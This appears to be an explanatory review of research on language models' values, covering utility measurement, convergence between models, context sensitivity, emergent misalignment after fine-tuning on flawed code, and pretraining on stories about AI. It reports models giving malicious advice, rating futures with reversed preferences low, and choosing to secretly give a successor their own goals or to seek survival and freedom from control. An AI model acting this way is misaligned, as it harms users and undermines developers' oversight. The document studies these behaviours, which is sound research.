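A model's account of its own wishes is weak evidence, so researchers have mostly studied what models choose. A choice between two described outcomes is still only words, but researchers can check thousands of these choices for consistency. They can also compare models from different developers, or change one step in how a model is made and see whether its choices change.

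### How developers make a model

A developer begins with an architecture, the plan of a network that turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The calculations use adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which start out random. In pretraining, the network tries to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled role. The developer then turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Of the three senses of "underlying technology", the architecture belongs to what a mind is made of, pretraining and later training are the process that produces it, and the industry that pays for the work is the economic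 base. The economic base presumably affects what developers train for, but it is hard to vary in an experiment.

### Are a model's choices consistent?

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 18 models that anyone can download and 5 proprietary ones, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

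They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the model considers it, around an average μ and with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is a standard curve from statistics that turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose a cure for malaria has an average utility of 2 and a parrot has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the cure 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until they match the model's real choices as closely as possible. If the model has no consistent ranking, no set of numbers will match them well.

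As models grew larger, the match improved and cycles of preference like the fruit lover's became rarer. Three outcomes form three pairs, which gives eight possible combinations of choices, and two of those are cycles. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

These preferences don't seem to come only from the A-or-B format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A simple statistical method could also predict a large model's utilities quite well from its internal activity.

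In one alarming example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The underlying difference in utility may be less extreme than that ratio suggests, because the researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Each tenfold increase in lives then adds the same amount of utility, so a fairly modest gap in utility between two countries can produce a tenfold difference in lives.

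Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. This resembles Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that rating such a future low in a questionnaire is not the same as resisting it.

### Why do abler models agree?

More capable models had more similar utilities, which is the finding that bears most directly on the convergence thesis. The researchers ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and compared every pair. High-scoring models resembled each other much more than low-scoring ones did, even when they came from different developers.

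Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models have more similar values because developers pretrain them on much the same text. They did not test this by varying the text, and their results also fit the view that intelligence leads to moral truth, because more capable models have usually also been trained on more of the text that other models share.

Part of the trend may arise because weak models answer more erratically, which makes their values look less alike than they are. Suppose the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.8, whatever the models' size. If noise makes up half the variation in each small model's measured utilities, the measured correlation will be only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If noise makes up 5% of the variation in large models, the measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, nearly double, although the true correlation is the same.

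Models also agree on questions that have no correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to pick one answer where many would do equally well. When the category was trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". Among the models that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of answers were "mustard". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Intelligence is unlikely to explain the agreement about trees, and whatever does explain it could also make models agree about lives and money.

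*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared models at different stages of training to find out when this sameness begins, and concluded that later training can amplify it but does not introduce it. Base models already gave similar outputs before they were trained as assistants, which supports the explanation that the sameness comes from shared text. *The One-Word Census* adds that the most conformist models are assistants with extensive later training, and that models from the same family share particular rare answers. Both stages therefore seem to contribute. Neither study measured values directly, though, and a model that always answers "oak" might still have quite unusual views about honesty.

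On other questions, models hardly agree. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models from three families how likely a described traveller was to fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model was fairly consistent, but answers differed greatly between models. Two large Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, named the same favourite destination for only 30% of the travellers. Results for restaurants and household products also varied between models.

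These answers are partly predictions about travellers, so they don't purely reflect what the models want. But they are evidence against the idea that capable models converge on everything. If text causes models to agree, we should expect them to agree that a life matters more than a thousand dollars, because a great deal of writing implies it. We should also expect them to differ about where a graduate from Indianapolis should go on holiday, because very little writing settles that question.

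### A survey of 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of models with human beings in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. They put each question in 625 settings, so every model answered about 150,000 times. They converted the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition, stimulation and benevolence, and scored the answers of about 95,000 human respondents in the same way.

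They report that advanced models "crystallize" into a narrow core of values at the edge of the human range or beyond it, rather than reflecting the variety of human values. Their own figures make this hard to accept. The table shows how far some models are from the average person, on a scale where the average distance between people is 0.527.

| Model | Developer | Distance from the human average | Highest-scoring value |
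| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1.505 | Universalism |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.974 | Stimulation |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 0.920 | Stimulation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.608 | Achievement |
| Doubao 1.5 | ByteDance | 0.536 | Universalism |
| Hunyuan 7B | Tencent | 0.410 | Hedonism |

If one town is 15 miles from London and another is 5, they must be at least 10 miles apart. By the same reasoning, Gemini and Doubao must be at least 1.505 − 0.536 = 0.969 apart, which is 1.8 times the average distance between people. They can both belong to a tight core only if "tight" allows for differences larger than those ordinarily found between people.

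The claim has some basis. Of the twelve proprietary models in the full table, nine have stimulation as their highest value and most closely resemble the same small group of people, who are fond of novelty, power and independence. But six of those nine are OpenAI models. The figures show more clearly that each model's answers vary little from one setting to the next, which does not mean that different models agree.

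The conversion into ten values is also questionable, because language models did it. Five of them voted on which values each survey question measures, and four of the five were among the models under study. All five chose stimulation and conformity for a question about the importance of friends, although benevolence, which Schwartz's theory defines as care for the people close to you, seems a more natural choice.

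Zhang and colleagues also set out a regression that could help to separate the causes. For each of the ten values, it has the form

score = β₀ + β₁ × log(number of parameters) + β₂ × (later training) + β₃ × (family) + error

Here β₁ is the effect of size, β₂ is the difference between an assistant and a base model of the same size and family, and β₃ is whatever distinguishes one family from another. The paper doesn't report these coefficients, so it gives no basis for saying that size, later training or family matters most.

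Even with the coefficients, the regression could not isolate the effect of architecture. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design lineage, training data and methods, so β₃ would combine the effects of all three. Developers also keep the sizes of many proprietary models secret, so the researchers had to estimate them.

The paper reports how some models' values changed during later training. The next table gives each model's distance from the human average before and after that training. These distances are measured on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, so they are not comparable with the numbers above.

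| Model | Parameters | Base model | After later training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1.7 | 7.7 |

Zhang and colleagues write that later training moves the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models almost directly towards human values. In this generation, the three larger models did move that way, but the two smaller ones moved a long way in the other direction. Flattening ten dimensions into two distorts distances, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, later training can clearly change a model's answers a great deal, and the direction of the change is hard to predict from the model family.

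### The same question for a school essay and for Reddit

A preference hardly counts as a value if it disappears when the model is writing something else. Mazeika's team had found that rewording or translating a question made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They gave five models the same choices, either with no task or while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

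They used 50 outcomes and had each model compare every pair 20 times in each context. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever they were writing.

The details were much less stable. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts by more than chance would explain. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio of utilities for pairs of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The monetary value of a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

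The priorities expressed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, varied with the context. In a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only one of these contexts could lead to the wrong conclusion about the others.

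Such a result may mean that the model's preferences really change with the task, or that the model is predicting what a school essay would be expected to say, much as a student can argue one side of a debate without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, the ten-to-one exchange rate between Japanese and American lives looks more like a measurement taken in one situation than a settled value of GPT-4o.

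In a companion test, the same models compared 15 countries, for example on which had better "vibes" or a longer life expectancy. Changing the context made a significant difference 37% of the time. Rewording the question, which the researchers tested on Llama 70B, did so only 10% of the time. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama the least. So although larger models are more consistent within one context, greater ability does not seem to make their preferences more stable between contexts.

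This is also one of the few studies that compare architectures. In most models, every parameter contributes to every word. In a "mixture of experts" model, a switching mechanism sends each word to a few specialised parts of the network. This kind of model was no more or less stable than the others, although one might expect it to have something like different personalities for different tasks. But the models also differed in size, developer and training, so the study could easily have missed an effect of architecture.

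Trhlik and colleagues think the sensitivity to context comes from pretraining, since it appeared in every model regardless of developer or architecture. Pretraining text does contain Reddit posts and school essays with quite different attitudes. But all five models had also been trained as assistants, and that training may have taught them to adapt to the task. Running the same tests on the base models would help settle this.

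### Bigger models and better films

If greater ability by itself changed preferences, it should have much the same effect in every family of models. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers. They chose 80 films that were favourites of critics but not box-office hits, 80 hits that critics had not honoured, and 40 films that were both. Each model made 20,000 choices between pairs of these films.

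All eight models preferred the critics' favourites to the hits, and in every family the larger model's preference was stronger. At first sight, taste seems to improve with intelligence. The table gives the percentage of choices in which the models chose each type of film over the ordinary hits.

| Developer | Critics' favourites, smaller model | Critics' favourites, larger model | Films that were both, smaller model | Films that were both, larger model |
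| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 70.3 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Mistral | 77.1 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Anthropic | 65.6 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Alibaba | 66.3 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 85.2 |

A small model may simply have learned too little about *Pather Panchali*, an Indian film from 1955, to prefer it to *Cars 2*. Jee and Shaw test this explanation with films that are both famous and loved by critics, such as *The Godfather*, which every model's training data covers well. If larger models differ only in having learned more about obscure films, preference for the critics' lesser-known favourites should increase with model size, but preference for the famous ones should not.

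This explanation fits OpenAI's and Mistral's models well, but not Anthropic's and Alibaba's, because their larger models also favoured the famous films more. Some other difference between the smaller and larger models, perhaps in their later training, must be affecting preferences in those two families. So preferences changed with size in the same direction in all four families, but apparently for different reasons.

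The amount written about acclaimed films doesn't fully explain why the models prefer them. The critics' favourites had a median of about 26,000 votes on the film website IMDb, against 313,000 for the hits. A film's rating predicted the models' choices much better than its number of votes. This suggests that a model learns from text what writers admire as well as what they mention. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience, the ranking changed almost completely. A model can represent both critics' and the public's tastes, and the question it is asked helps determine which it uses.

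### Changing only the later training

Comparing finished models always leaves several possible causes for any difference in their values. A better method is to train copies of one model differently and compare the copies, since they share an architecture and pretraining.

Betley and colleagues did something like this almost by accident. They gave GPT-4o further training only on computer code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it by training models on bad advice in many fields, and even on examples that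 look harmless individually.

Before treating this as a change of values, we need to know whether the training also damaged the model's abilities. A damaged model may give deadly advice about electricity because it can no longer distinguish safe practices from dangerous ones. Domingues and colleagues note that the usual tests don't separate a change of values from a loss of ability well. The test results also depend on a handful of questions and on which model judges the answers.

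They designed their own test, EMERGE, to fix this. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and compared each trained model with its original on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the training, so a model trained on insecure code was not asked for malicious software. They measured ability, coherence and refusals separately.

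For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy on the same prompts but with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Neither further training nor the subject of the prompts can explain the change, so the bad answers must be responsible. However, they ran each training only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

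The content of the training also affects the kind of misalignment that appears. In earlier work that Domingues and colleagues describe, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful things directly. EMERGE confirmed that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

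*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually mastered the training task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. In closed models, where the researchers could not stop partway, gentler training removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Two versions of one model can therefore be almost equally good at a task but differ a lot in how they treat people.

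But the same study found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). That could mean larger networks generalise more from what they learn, which would be an effect of architecture. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in their training data. Other researchers have reported emergent misalignment in many more models, including small ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how strictly each study defines it.

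The effect of training also depends on what the model was like beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any harmful training. They could use these recordings to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards, even when the recordings came from the base model. Later training seems to act on tendencies that pretraining has already created.

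One proposed explanation fits this well. A base model has learned to write as many different characters, including villains. When it trains on insecure code that nobody asked for, the easiest way to predict that code may be to become a little more like a character who would write it, and that character also gives vicious advice. Researchers still disagree about this explanation, but it would explain how training on code could change a model's advice about electricity.

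### Changing what a model reads about AI

If pretraining supplies the characters, changing the pretraining text should change which character a model plays. Most developers can't test this, because pretraining is expensive and done only once per model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters each. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor.

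The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

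The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as survival, resources or freedom from control. The invented documents covered situations like those in one group of questions but not those in a second group, which the researchers used to test whether any effect would spread.

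| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a very large effect, including in situations the documents never mentioned. The evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse is weaker. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from models with no strong tendency either way. These stories also made no difference to the second group of questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices in both groups, which is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

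Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, including training to refuse harmful requests. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model first trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the one first trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it.

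Adding the documents caused a large change in choices but lowered average performance on seven standard tests by at most 4 percentage points. This fits the view that, at this level of ability, much the same skill can go with quite different preferences, and it even gives a little support to strong orthogonality. But Claude Opus 4.5, another language model, wrote the questions and both options from existing texts about AI safety, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals stranger than the ones those texts discuss.

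The test also measures what a model says an AI would do, which might differ from what the model itself would do with real tools over several days. Other assistants trained to behave well wrote the documents in this experiment, and such assistants may also have written many of the later documents in circulation, so a model can pick up another model's values by reading its text. The text is still the source of the change. In this respect the experiment supports Heylighen's view that models absorb values from what they read, and it also shows that developers can choose those values.

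### Which technology makes the difference?

The results mainly support the view that values are shaped by "underlying technology" in the second sense, the process that produces a mind. When researchers kept the architecture the same and changed either the pretraining text or the later training, models' choices changed a great deal, while their abilities changed much less. Knowing what text a model was trained on and what its developers rewarded would therefore help to predict its preferences. It would help more with broad preferences, such as whether lives come before money, than with exact exchange rates, which depend on what the model is doing at the time.

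There is too little evidence to conclude whether architecture shapes a language model's values. Nearly all current models use variants of one design, the transformer, and are trained on overlapping collections of human text. Their training has differed, but their architectures are so similar that comparing them shows little about what values a different architecture would produce. Human history has a similar gap, since people's economies have differed much more than their brains.

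The missing comparison is between different architectures with identical training. Researchers could train a transformer and a recurrent network on the same documents in the same order, then give both the same later training. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. They would need to train several copies of each, starting from different random parameters, because even two transformers with identical training might end up with somewhat different preferences. If preferences differed more between the architectures than between copies of the same one, architecture would be the likely cause. The models would also have to be equally capable, because a weaker model's mistakes could look like different values.

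With three copies of each design at the size that Tice and colleagues used, this experiment would take about 120,000 hours of processor time, which a large laboratory could manage. However, it would test only minds that learn from human writing. If both networks came to prefer lives to money, that might be because both had learned only from text that people wrote.
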